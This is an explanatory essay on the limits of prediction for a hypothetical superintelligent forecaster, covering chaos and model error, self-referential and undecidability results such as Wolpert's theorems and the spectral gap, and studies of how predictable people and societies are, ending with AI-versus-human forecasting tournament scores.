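The senior can account for her uncertainty by calculating the outcome of every starting value she considers possible. If she gives a 10 percent probability to the values that lead to an almost empty pond, she gives an almost empty pond a 10 percent chance. That is the right chance given what she knows, because the true law gives the correct outcome for each starting value. The freshman starts with the same probabilities, but his law assigns them to the wrong outcomes.

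Frigg and colleagues use an imaginary casino to show how costly this can be. The freshman takes bets on the population four weeks ahead and sets the odds from his forecasts, which still look good that far out. Nine gamblers start with £1,000 each. Each picks a range of probabilities and bets a tenth of their money on outcomes whose probability the freshman puts in that range. They know nothing that he doesn't, yet after 2,500 rounds seven have at least ten times their original money. When Frigg's team gave the casino £1 million and reran the game from 2,048 starting points, the casino never survived more than 40 rounds.

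The casino loses so much because small errors in low probabilities make a big difference to payouts. If the freshman gives an outcome a 1 percent chance, a winning £1 bet pays £100. If the true chance is 4 percent, gamblers get back £4 on average for every £1 they bet.

Frigg and colleagues suggest that the freshman should treat no outcome as less likely than some minimum. With a minimum of 20 percent, a bet never pays more than five times the stake, and none of the nine gamblers gets rich. But if an outcome has a 95 percent chance in the model, the minimum raises the chance of its opposite from 5 to 20 percent. The two then add up to 115 percent, so these numbers aren't probabilities. Frigg and colleagues accept this, and argue that an imperfect model doesn't justify ordinary probabilities.

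The example doesn't require such a drastic conclusion. The freshman's range of starting values covers his uncertainty about the fish but not about the law. If he also added a random error of up to 0.005 each week, his eight-week forecast would cover most of the possible populations. It would be much less useful, but it wouldn't rule out what actually happens. To choose the size of that error, though, he would need some idea of how wrong his law is.

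### The hawkmoth dispute

In 2013 Erica Thompson coined the term "hawkmoth effect", by analogy with the butterfly effect, for the idea that small errors in a model's equations can ruin its forecasts. Researchers have disagreed ever since about how common the effect is.

Frigg and colleagues base their general argument on structural stability. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if small changes to its equations change its possible paths only slightly. Mathematicians have proved that some systems can't be approximated by any structurally stable one. Frigg's team concludes that people who forecast with nonlinear models, in which effects aren't proportional to their causes, should have to show that their models are structurally stable. They acknowledge that this is a plausibility argument and that nobody has proved a link between structural instability and bad forecasts.

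Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability implies very little about forecasts. Stability has to hold for every model in some neighbourhood of the true one, so a single exception in each neighbourhood is enough to rule it out. All the other nearby models might still forecast almost perfectly. Their example is the solar system, which lacks structural stability but which astronomers predict very well. They add that the theorems don't establish how likely a system is to be unstable.

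They also point out that the usual definition of structural stability doesn't apply to the logistic map. The definition requires that each state could have come from only one earlier state, but in the freshman's equation a pond that is 30 percent full and one that is 70 percent full both become 84 percent full. These objections are convincing, so the fish pond remains an example with no general theorem to support it.

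Nabergall and colleagues argue that the example is biased towards showing the hawkmoth effect. Frigg's team calls two laws close if they give similar results after one step. Mixing a tiny amount of any other law into the original produces a law that passes this test. The nearby laws therefore include some that soon diverge from the original and others that never do, and there is no reason to think that the pond's law is typical of the mistakes scientists make.

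This works better as a general warning than as a criticism of the pond example. The two pond equations are also close by a stricter standard, since their slopes are as steep as 4 but never differ by more than 0.08. The forecasts diverge because the pond is chaotic and its errors double every week, so most persistent errors of that size would have had a similar effect. Such errors usually matter much less in a system that isn't chaotic. For example, a saver who assumes 2.00 percent annual interest when the true rate is 2.01 percent will misjudge their balance by only about 0.1 percent after ten years.

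According to Nabergall and colleagues, climate modellers find that small changes to their models mostly make little difference. But the European and American weather models, which Nabergall and colleagues consider only slightly different, disagreed about Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Seven to ten days before it came ashore, the European model predicted that it would hit the New York area, while the American one predicted that it would go out to sea. The researchers agree that such small differences can matter more than errors in the starting state, and think people have to find out case by case when they do.

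In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reject these criticisms and maintain that errors in the structure of a structurally unstable model limit its ability to produce probabilities that people can act on. But Nabergall and colleagues dispute this very inference, because small errors in an unstable model can still be harmless. The 2014 claim was also broader, covering any nonlinear model with "only the slightest" structural error.

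### Rival laws that fit all the data

Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, defines the effect more precisely and proves that a weaker form of it exists. He calls a set of laws structurally chaotic around a given law if, from any starting state, laws in the set that are arbitrarily close to the given one can lead almost anywhere. He shows that the set of all possible laws is structurally chaotic around the true law whenever the true law is chaotic, meaning that any region of states eventually spreads into every other region. This remains true if scientists keep only the laws that match every past observation and differ from the true law elsewhere by less than their instruments can detect.

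The proof changes the law at a single point. Suppose nobody has ever seen the pond exactly 84.9098294 percent full. A rival law could match the true one everywhere except at that state, where its prediction for the next week's population would be off by a billionth. No existing data would count against the rival, and chaos would eventually turn the tiny error into a large one. With the right choice of error, the rival law could predict nearly any later population.

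Mayo-Wilson notes that this is a version of the problem of induction, which asks how past observations can justify beliefs about the future. It limits what we can prove from data, but it is a smaller threat to forecasts. He proves that some nearby laws make badly wrong forecasts, but doesn't claim that most do. A system that preferred simple laws would also give very little weight to a law with an exception at a single arbitrary population. It would have to give more weight to the pond's true law, because that one is short and has no such exceptions.

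Mayo-Wilson also doubts that structural instability is a good counterpart to chaos. The definitions of structural instability don't mention probability, and nearly all of them concern a single step in time, whereas chaos involves what happens much later. Nabergall's team largely agrees with him on this point.

### Finding and correcting the error

The freshman never checks his forecasts against the pond, but a superintelligent system would certainly check its own. If it could count the fish to within 0.1 percent of the pond's capacity, it could tell the two laws apart in roughly ten weeks by comparing each week's count with the forecast made the week before. If its counts were accurate only to 1 percent, it would need about a hundred times as long.

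The system could also correct the forecasts without understanding the fish. If it plotted the freshman's errors against his predictions, it would find a smooth hump, 0.005 high in the middle and zero at both ends. Subtracting the hump from each prediction would give the true law. In practice, the system would know the hump only approximately, and chaos would amplify the remaining error. Reducing the error in the law a hundredfold would extend the forecast by less than seven weeks, as it would for an error in the starting state.

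Another remedy is to consider forecasts from several models with different structures and give each a weight (Boettiger, 2022). In *Predicting under Structural Uncertainty*, Bschir and Braunack-Mayer (2018) argue that Frigg's team underrates the statistical tools for doing this, but accept that the problem is serious for climate science.

Frigg and colleagues doubt that mixing models solves the problem. They object that nobody can define the set of all possible models, that there is no natural way to spread probability over so many, and that the models people try may not include a correct one. Solomonoff induction answers the first two objections in principle, because it covers every computable law and gives simpler laws more weight. The weights depend somewhat on the choice of programming language, but enough data would overcome that dependence. A superintelligent system's approximation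 would cover far more laws than any human team could try, and the pond's true law is short enough that it would probably be among them.

If a system forecasts with a weighted mixture of possible laws and every one of them is wrong, more data will typically make it overconfident. The data shift nearly all the weight to the least bad law, much as they would shift it towards the true law if the mixture contained it. A careful system would therefore keep checking its forecasts against what happened, and widen them if they proved too narrow.

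### Forecasts that can't be checked

All of these remedies depend on comparing forecasts with outcomes. *Escape from model land* calls tasks that allow many such comparisons "weather-like". A weather forecaster gets a new result every day and soon learns how wrong a model tends to be.

A single event is usually weak evidence about whether a model's probabilities are right. Suppose a model gives a disaster a 1 percent chance when the true chance is 10 percent. Over 100 similar cases, about ten disasters would occur instead of the one the model predicted, and the mistake would be obvious. With only one case, there is a 90 percent chance that no disaster happens, and that outcome would very slightly favour the wrong model.

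A correction can also stop working when the system changes. If someone added a predator to the pond, the old hump might no longer describe the freshman's errors. *Escape from model land* uses the term "Big Surprises" for important developments that a model can't reproduce, and argues that they invalidate its probabilities altogether. Nabergall and colleagues mention the ozone hole over Antarctica, which depended on chemical reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. No model without those reactions, and no mixture of such models, could have predicted the hole from any starting state.

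Climate forecasts have both problems. Bradley and colleagues criticise a British project that gave a 50 percent chance that London's rainfall would fall by 20 to 30 percent by 2080. Nobody can check such a forecast against a long series of similar cases. The earlier version of Nabergall's paper, *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2017), replies that climate projections concern averages under different levels of greenhouse gases and aren't meant to depend on the exact starting state. That makes them less vulnerable to the kind of failure seen in the fish pond. But Frigg and colleagues point out that two similar laws can have different long-run averages, and that a changing climate has no settled averages to return to.

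People can still accurately forecast some events that have never happened. Engineers sent a spacecraft past Pluto on the first attempt because they had tested the law of gravity on many other objects. A superintelligent system could likewise test the parts of a model separately. It might have predicted the ozone hole from laboratory experiments if it had thought to try the relevant reactions.

This is harder when the parts interact on a scale that no laboratory can reproduce. Nabergall and colleagues note that some climate models predict a collapse of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation as the world warms, while others that mix the ocean's water in similar ways do not. A superintelligent system could measure that mixing much more precisely and perhaps rule out some of the models. If the remaining models still disagreed, it would have to estimate the odds of a collapse without having seen one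 under the same conditions.

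## What could no predictor inside the world know, even with exact data?

Even with exact data, the true laws and unlimited computing power, a superintelligent system would differ from Laplace's demon because it would be part of the world it was predicting, and its predictions could change what happened.

### A lamp that does the opposite

Imagine that engineers connect a lamp to a screen. One minute before noon, the system has to show "on" or "off" on the screen, as a prediction of the lamp's state at noon. If the screen shows "on", a switch turns the lamp off. If it shows "off", the switch turns the lamp on. With 1 for on and 0 for off, a prediction $p$ puts the lamp in the state $1-p$, so a correct prediction would need

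$$p = 1 - p$$

The only solution is one half, which is neither on nor off. The system may understand the wiring perfectly and know how the lamp will respond to either prediction, but it can't show a true prediction on the screen.

The predictor can still predict the lamp in private. If it has decided to show "on", it can tell an engineer in another room that the lamp will be off, and it will be right. It can also truthfully say that the lamp will be on if the screen shows "off". Its predictions of eclipses aren't affected, because the moon doesn't respond to the screen.

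A system can correctly predict some devices that respond to its predictions. Suppose a heater makes a room 24 degrees at noon if the system predicts 18, and 18 degrees if it predicts 24. If the heater adjusts smoothly in between, the system can announce 21 and be right. In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) rejects an earlier claim that a prediction can't allow for the effect of somebody learning it, and points out that control engineers have methods for doing that. Those methods fail for the lamp because it jumps between two states with nothing in between.

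### A question every device gets wrong

Wolpert extended the problem from prediction to observation, memory and control. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simple version. Let $U$ be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$:

- The setup, $X(u)$, is how someone has set up the device in history $u$, including the question they have put to it.
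- The conclusion, $Y(u)$, is the device's answer in that history, which is 1 for yes and $-1$ for no.

Let $\Gamma(u)$ be some fact about the history, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy or clear at noon. The device infers $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ such that every history with $X(u) = x$ satisfies

$$Y(u) = 1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma$$

In the weather example, this means someone can set up the device to answer "Will it be cloudy?" or "Will it be clear?", and its answer is sure to be right.

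Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has some fact it can't infer. To prove it, let $\Gamma$ be the device's own answer, $Y$. One of the questions is then "Is your answer no?" To answer correctly, the device would have to answer yes in exactly those histories where it answers no. It can't give both answers in the same history, so no setup lets it infer $\Gamma$.

The same question can be phrased as one about the world's future state. Suppose that a computer is asked a question at 10 o'clock and displays its answer at 11. Let $H$ be the set of all states the world could be in at noon if the computer displays "yes" at 11, and let the question be whether the world will be outside $H$ at noon. If the laws are deterministic and never turn two different states into the same one, the world will be outside $H$ exactly when the computer doesn't display "yes", so either answer is wrong. Wolpert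 adds that the computer's answer would still be wrong even if its input included the correct one.

The proof relies only on the device's answer being one of the facts about the world, not on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of the computer. It would therefore apply even in a small, orderly world with a finite number of states, and even to a machine that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. It doesn't apply to a demon outside the world, because that demon's answers aren't part of any history in $U$. Laplace didn't say whether his intellect was inside the world or outside it. *Against free will in the contemporary natural sciences* (2016) stresses that determinism doesn't imply predictability. A failed prediction therefore doesn't show that the world contains any chance.

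### Two predictors

A second device could often infer what the first one can't, for instance by observing it and reporting its output. But adding more devices doesn't produce one that infers everything. If a supervisor chooses which device to consult, the whole team is a single device with one final answer, and the theorem applies to that answer.

Wolpert's second theorem is that two devices can't both infer each other if any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Suppose someone asks Bob, "Is Alice's answer yes?" and asks Alice, "Is Bob's answer no?" Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so at least one of them must be wrong. A world therefore couldn't contain two superintelligent systems that were both infallible about each other.

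The second theorem becomes much weaker if the devices only have to be right most of the time. Wolpert says that randomness makes it "barely true". Bob and Alice conflict only when Bob has to say whether Alice's answer is yes and Alice has to say whether Bob's is no, or vice versa. If they both get the same question, they can both be right. Wolpert scores accuracy so that 0 is as good as guessing and 1 is perfect. He shows that both devices can score as close to 1 as you like if the conflict is rare enough. In his example, if the conflict arises in 4 percent of histories, both devices score about 0.98.

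A stronger limit applies if someone chooses the two questions independently, with equal chances. The conflict then arises half the time, and Wolpert proves that the product of the two scores can't exceed 1/4. Both devices can score 1/2, which means each is right three-quarters of the time on average. If Bob is always right, Alice does no better than guessing.

### How much do these theorems rule out?

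Wolpert calls some of his proofs "almost trivial" and says their interest lies in what they imply. The proofs rule out a device that can answer every question about its own world correctly. But a device fails Wolpert's test if it gets even one question wrong, and the only question the first theorem guarantees it will get wrong is about its own answer. A system that failed only on such questions would still know nearly everything people want to know. Wolpert accepts that the limits are often "not relevant", because people usually care about particular questions.

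He also proves that for any given fact, some device can infer it, but his definition of inference includes being right by accident. A device counts as able to answer "Will it rain?" with a no if there is some setup in which it always outputs no and it never rains, even if nobody has asked it about rain. This broad definition strengthens his impossibility results, because they rule out even accidental success. But it also means that his possibility results don't show that anyone could build a useful forecaster.

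An earlier paper, Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, is closer to ordinary forecasting. It proves that no computer can be sure of correctly predicting every outside system before the event if the world could contain another computer just as powerful. A superintelligent system might therefore predict the weather and the planets very well but fail to predict an equally powerful rival.

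### Particles that compute

Wolpert's theorems apply to any computer, however powerful. Ordinary computers also can't answer some questions that aren't about themselves. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose that a program $H$ could always predict correctly whether a program stops on a given input. Someone could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to predict whether that program stops when given its own text. $D$ then runs forever if $H$ predicts that the program stops, and stops if $H$ predicts that it runs forever. When $D$ receives its own text, it does the opposite of what $H$ predicted, just like the lamp, so $H$ cannot always be correct. A yes-or-no problem that no general method can solve is called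 undecidable.

Some physical systems can carry out computations, so questions about them can be undecidable too. In 1990 Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitable arrangement of forces in three dimensions can imitate any computer. In such systems, the digits of the particle's position serve as the computer's memory. Stretching distances tenfold, for instance, turns a position of 0.3714 into 3.714, which brings the next digit to where it can affect the motion. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (2025) gives a general definition of such systems, in which the path enters a particular region only if the program stops. No general method can determine whether any given program will stop, so none can determine whether the path will ever enter that region, even from its exact starting point.

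This differs from chaos, where forecasts fail because of small errors in the starting state. With exact data, a forecaster could calculate where Moore's particle will be at any given time. But the forecaster can't always determine whether something will ever happen, because even if it hasn't happened in a million years, it might still happen later.

Miranda and Ramos (2025) showed in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* that even a ball bouncing between fixed walls in a plane can imitate any computer. No general method can determine whether such a ball's path will eventually repeat.

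A real ball couldn't do this. On a table one metre wide, the smallest error quantum mechanics allows leaves only about 16 usable digits in the ball's position. A computer with a 16-digit memory has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or repeat a state, and a system with enough computing power could find out which. *Goedel and Physics* makes the general point that a problem may be well defined mathematically even if nobody can create the precise conditions that make it undecidable.

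### An undecidable property of materials

The best-known undecidable problem in physics concerns the spectral gap, which is the energy needed to raise a material from its lowest-energy state to the next one. The gap largely determines how a material behaves at low temperatures. *Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) describes how Seth Lloyd connected energy gaps to the halting problem in 1992, using Richard Feynman's design for a quantum computer. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proved that the problem is undecidable for a simple type of model, in which identical particles form an endless square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rules everywhere.

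For each whole number $n$, they wrote down rules that give the grid a gap of at least 1 if a certain computer program stops on input $n$, and no gap if it runs forever. The lowest-energy state of the grid contains a record of the program running. A pattern of tiles divides the grid into squares of many sizes, each with its own copy of the record. If the program stops, every square large enough for it to finish adds a little energy. Larger grids contain more of these squares, and their combined energy opens the gap.

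Anyone who could always determine whether there was a gap could therefore solve the halting problem. Approximating the gap doesn't help, because it is either zero or at least 1. Extrapolating from larger and larger grids can also fail, because the gap may seem absent until the grid reaches some enormous size that no general method can calculate.

The result matters because physicists often reason about infinite grids, and it shows that one of their standard methods can fail. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) discusses the objection that the result is meaningless because computers can calculate the properties of any finite grid. A superintelligent system has as much computing power as it needs, so it could calculate the gap of any real piece of material, or cool the material and measure the gap. The physicist James Hartle, in *Scientific Knowledge from the Perspective of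 Quantum Cosmology*, argues that the most interesting limits concern things that are easy to measure but difficult to compute. A system that can wait for the measurement will still learn these things.

Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial" and say they don't know whether the result would survive small changes. In 2020, a team that included Cubitt and Perez-Garcia proved a similar result for chains of particles. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) showed in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* that a tiny change can destroy the undecidability in these chains.

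The chain's undecidability depends on two energies that almost cancel, leaving each segment with a tiny energy bonus. For a segment of ten particles, the bonus is less than one part in $10^{308}$. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add a small energy penalty to every boundary between segments. However small this penalty is, it outweighs the bonus in all segments above a certain length. A forecaster then only has to check chains up to that length, which is a finite calculation.

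The researchers chose this change, so the result doesn't show that every disturbance would have the same effect. They also leave open whether a small change could make the two-dimensional problem decidable, though they don't expect a comparably simple one to disrupt the rigid pattern of tiles that the problem relies on.

### Systems without shortcuts

An astronomer can calculate where a planet circling a star will be in a thousand years without working through every day in between. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram argued that many other systems have no such shortcut. He called them computationally irreducible, meaning that finding their state after a given number of steps takes about as much work as going through all the steps.

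One of Wolfram's main examples is Rule 30, which fills a grid with black and white squares, one row at a time. The colour of each new square depends only on the three nearest squares in the row above, but the resulting pattern looks largely random. His case for irreducibility rested mostly on computer experiments like this, and failing to find a shortcut doesn't prove that there isn't one.

An irreducible system can still be decidable. Anyone can find the millionth row of Rule 30 by computing the first million rows, but no amount of computation is guaranteed to settle whether a given program will ever stop.

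A forecast of an irreducible process can't skip steps, but it can run through them faster than the process does. If a natural process takes one second per step and a computer takes a billionth of a second, the computer can forecast the process far in advance. The limit matters most when the process is as fast as the forecaster's own hardware, and the clearest example is the forecaster itself. If a system had a method that always predicted the result of its own calculations in half the time they would take, it could apply the method to the method and get the result in a quarter of the time, then an eighth, and so on until even the hardest calculation took almost no time. That is impossible, so there can't be such a method. A system may be able to guess what it will conclude, but it often has to finish thinking to be sure.

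### Predicting a discovery

The philosopher Karl Popper used a related argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against claims to have found laws that determine the course of history. He argued that history is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict scientifically. Anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, they would have to describe a wheel, and they would then have invented it.

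The main objection to Popper's argument is that people can predict a great deal about a discovery without knowing its content. A system that starts calculating the ten-billionth digit of pi can predict that it will know the digit by noon, and that the digit will be between 0 and 9. Astronomers can say when a new telescope will be able to detect a certain kind of planet, and economists might predict what a cheap battery would do to car sales without knowing how to make one. Popper's argument doesn't rule out any of these forecasts, and some may be enough to predict important parts of history.

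The argument also applies only to predictions of one's own knowledge. A superintelligent system that already understood a theory could predict that human physicists would find it, and perhaps roughly when, as a teacher can predict what a class will work out next. The system couldn't predict the details of a theory that it would discover only later, but this limit is weak because predicting the theory would mean discovering it early.

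### Can a system work out its own prediction horizon?

In the preprint *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that no system that reasons by computation can always work out how far ahead it can trust its forecasts. The paper combines the exponential growth of errors in chaotic systems with Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements unproved, including the statement that the axioms are consistent.

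Ganguly defines a system's horizon as the longest time for which its forecasts from every starting state stay within a chosen error. He argues that to find its own horizon, the system would have to check its forecasts over unlimited periods, which he links to the halting problem. It would also have to prove things about its own reasoning, which he links to Gödel.

The paper only sketches a proof, and its appeals to the halting problem and Gödel's theorem are both weak. Ganguly doesn't show how a system that knew its horizon could solve the halting problem. Gödel's theorem says that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency, but such a system might still be able to prove a limit on the errors in a particular forecast. The paper's formula for the horizon is essentially the one for chaotic systems. A system that knows how large its initial errors are and how fast they grow has only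 a limited period to check, whereas the halting problem is hard because there is no limit on how long a program might run.

The general conclusion may still be right if it means that no single method works for every possible environment. A simpler argument for that doesn't need chaos. Suppose a lamp blinks once a second until some hidden program stops, and then goes dark. A forecast that the lamp will keep blinking holds until the program stops, or forever if it never does. A system that could always work out how long such forecasts would hold could solve the halting problem.

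Weather forecasters don't need a proof of how far ahead they can predict, because they can estimate it from past forecasts. Ganguly also suggests that mistakes accumulate in a language model's long chains of reasoning for similar reasons, but he presents this as an illustration and gives no measurements.

### Nearly right or usually right

A common objection to all these results is that they concern exact answers in the worst case, while most practical questions allow approximate answers. If "approximate" means close to the true answer, an approximate answer helps with a temperature but not with the lamp, where the only wrong answer is the opposite of the right one. It doesn't help with the spectral gap either.

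The objection is much stronger if it refers to a method that is right in most cases. Software engineers already have tools that prove many useful programs stop, even though no tool can do this for all programs. Wolpert's two devices can predict each other almost perfectly if the awkward pair of questions rarely comes up. Mathematicians designed the known undecidable materials to be undecidable. Clouds and planets also don't change course in response to forecasts.

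But other people or systems can affect how rare the bad cases are. Anyone can build the lamp with a few pounds' worth of parts, and a system that has to announce its predictions to the lamp will be wrong every time. In a contest, an opponent with an exact copy of the system could run the copy to find out what the system will predict, then choose the opposite. If the system chose its prediction with a quantum coin, the copy couldn't reproduce the result, and the system would be right about half the time. The coin wouldn't help against the lamp, which responds only after the prediction is on the screen. People who hear forecasts about themselves can behave like the lamp or like the heater.

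## How predictable are people and societies?

People are often hard to forecast even when nobody tells them the forecast. Pollsters misjudge elections, and banks lend to customers who never repay. A superintelligent system could avoid many of these errors if they come from weak methods or missing data rather than from a limit on how predictable people are, but the errors alone don't show which is the cause.

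### Reading a score

Suppose that each event in a long series has a true chance $q$ of happening, and that a forecaster gives each one the probability $f$. The forecaster's expected Brier score is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2 = q(1-q) + (f-q)^2$$

The last term disappears if the forecaster gives the true chance, but $q(1-q)$ always remains. If $q$ is 70 percent, the best possible expected score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Someone who says 50 percent every time scores 0.25, so knowing the true chance improves the score by only 0.04. A forecaster who scores 0.22 has made three-quarters of that improvement, though the score may look mediocre.

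But a forecaster who scores 0.21 may not have reached the ceiling. In another series, 70 percent of the events might be certain to happen and the rest certain not to, with the forecaster unable to tell them apart. Saying 70 percent every time would again score 0.21 and be perfectly calibrated, but someone with the missing information could score 0. The forecaster's record would look the same in both cases, and also if the forecaster had the information but used a model too crude to extract it.

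Researchers can narrow down why predictions are inaccurate by changing one thing at a time. If many different methods get similar scores from the same data, a better method probably won't help much, unless the methods tried so far all share a weakness. If adding a new kind of data improves the score, more accurate predictions were possible than the old score suggested. The most direct test is to repeat the same situation many times and see how much the results vary, but nobody can do that with a person's life.

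### Predicting children's lives

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), by Matthew Salganik and colleagues, describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition in which teams tried many methods on the same data. The data came from researchers who had followed thousands of children born around 2000 in large American cities. The teams received 12,942 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades, the child's perseverance, the family's material hardship, whether the family had faced eviction, whether the main carer had lost a job, and whether the carer had taken part in job training. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of 4,242 families and tested them on families whose outcomes had been held back.

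*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that there were 160 teams. The best prediction of grades had an $R^2$ of 0.19, so its typical error was only about a tenth smaller than the error from always predicting the average. The best $R^2$ was also around 0.2 for material hardship, and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well as the winners with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one measuring the outcome, or something similar, at age nine.

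Scores for different outcomes are hard to compare. About 6 percent of the families in the training data had faced eviction, so someone who gave every family a 6 percent chance would get a Brier score of about 0.056 without knowing anything else about them. That score looks far better than the 0.21 in the earlier example only because evictions are rare.

The teams used very different methods but made their biggest errors on mostly the same families. This suggests that the data lacked something important about those families. But all the teams had only 2,121 examples to learn from, which could have limited them all. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, point out that even if every variable were a yes-or-no question, there would be $2^{12{,}942}$ possible sets of answers, far more than the number of people who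 have ever lived.

### What the survey missed

Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts. If $X$ is everything the data record about a child, $Y$ is the child's actual grade and $\hat{f}(X)$ is the prediction, then

$$E\big[(Y-\hat{f}(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat{f}(X)-E[Y \mid X])^2\big]$$

The first part, irreducible error, is how much grades vary among children who look identical in the data. The second part, learning error, is how far the predictions are from the average grade of such children. More examples or a better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

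The researchers interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out why children who looked similar in the data turned out differently. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best algorithm had predicted badly.

Some grades had changed because of events after age nine. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella started to struggle at school. For one term, Charles did his online schooling in the basement, where he often played video games instead. His grades fell to 1.75 out of 4, when the algorithm had predicted 3.15. His mother then stopped him working downstairs, and his grades recovered.

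In other cases the survey had missed something that already existed. Lola's mother was doing illegal work when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents provided health insurance. Lola's grades were much better than predicted. Hennessey had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house.

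Lundberg's team defines irreducible error as error that can't be reduced using the same data, so it includes a lot that this report wouldn't count as irreducible uncertainty. Someone could have asked about Lola's neighbour or given Hennessey more answers to choose from. A forecaster who checked on Charles that term would have found out about the basement, though nobody could have measured it when he was nine. Medical records might have warned of some parents' deaths but not others.

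The interviews can't show how much of the error each cause explains. Most families can think of an event that might account for a bad year, and some children who lose a parent still do well at school. Lundberg and colleagues also found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. Different things mattered for each child, so a system would have to collect a great deal of information about everyone to capture them, and it would need many more examples to learn what that information meant. A superintelligent system could partly make up for having too few examples with what it knew about families from other sources.

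Newer models have used richer data. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens and colleagues trained a transformer on Danish records of people's jobs, incomes and health. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, with about 78 percent accuracy on a balanced test where guessing would be right half the time. But deaths at those ages are uncommon. If 3 percent of people died and the model was equally accurate for those who died and those who survived, only about one in ten of the people it flagged would die.

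Another project, *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025), used language models to predict the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they had written. The models did about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. Both projects suggest that ordinary surveys leave out useful information. They don't show how accurately the Fragile Families outcomes could be predicted at best, because they studied different outcomes in different populations, and someone's school grades in one term may be harder to predict than their eventual education.

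### Hit songs and viral posts

Nobody can rerun a life, but Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something close to it with a music market in 2006. About 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 little-known songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers divided many of the visitors into eight groups and showed each of them how often others in the same group had downloaded each song.

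Different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs, judged by the choices of visitors who saw no download counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere in the rankings. The songs were the same in every group, so even perfect knowledge of them wouldn't have been enough to predict the results.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The first song's share eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, so even a forecaster who knows the rule perfectly can't say at the start which song will win. But after 100 listeners, the forecaster can typically predict the final share to within about five percentage points.

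Researchers have found a similar pattern on social media. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread. They had detailed information about the posts, the users and the users' past success, but their best model explained less than half of the variation. They also simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they knew all the rules. Even there, a small error in judging a post's quality considerably reduced how much of its success they could predict. In 2014, Justin Cheng and colleagues had tried the easier task of predicting whether a photo that people had already shared a few times on Facebook would double its number of shares. They were right about 80 percent of the time.

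The ceiling that Martin's team found applies to a forecaster who knows only about the post, the users' public records and the network. A system that could read every user's mind might do much better than the team did. Without that access, a system would probably gain more from watching a post's first hour than from thinking harder about the post beforehand.

### AI enters the forecasting tournaments

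Elections, wars and company results are one-off events, but a forecaster who predicts hundreds of them builds up a record. Forecasting tournaments rely on these records, and the people with the best ones are known as superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So ordinary forecasters were well short of the limit on how accurately such events can be predicted.

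The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that trained people are close to the limit of how accurately geopolitical events such as elections can be forecast. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams of them, because much of the remaining error is unavoidable.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of AI forecasting programs, or bots, with a team of ten professional forecasters it calls Pros. Both teams answer the same questions before anyone knows the result, and each team's forecast combines those of its members. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what actually happened, divided by the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual result about 18 percent less probability than the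 Pros did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores so far:

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

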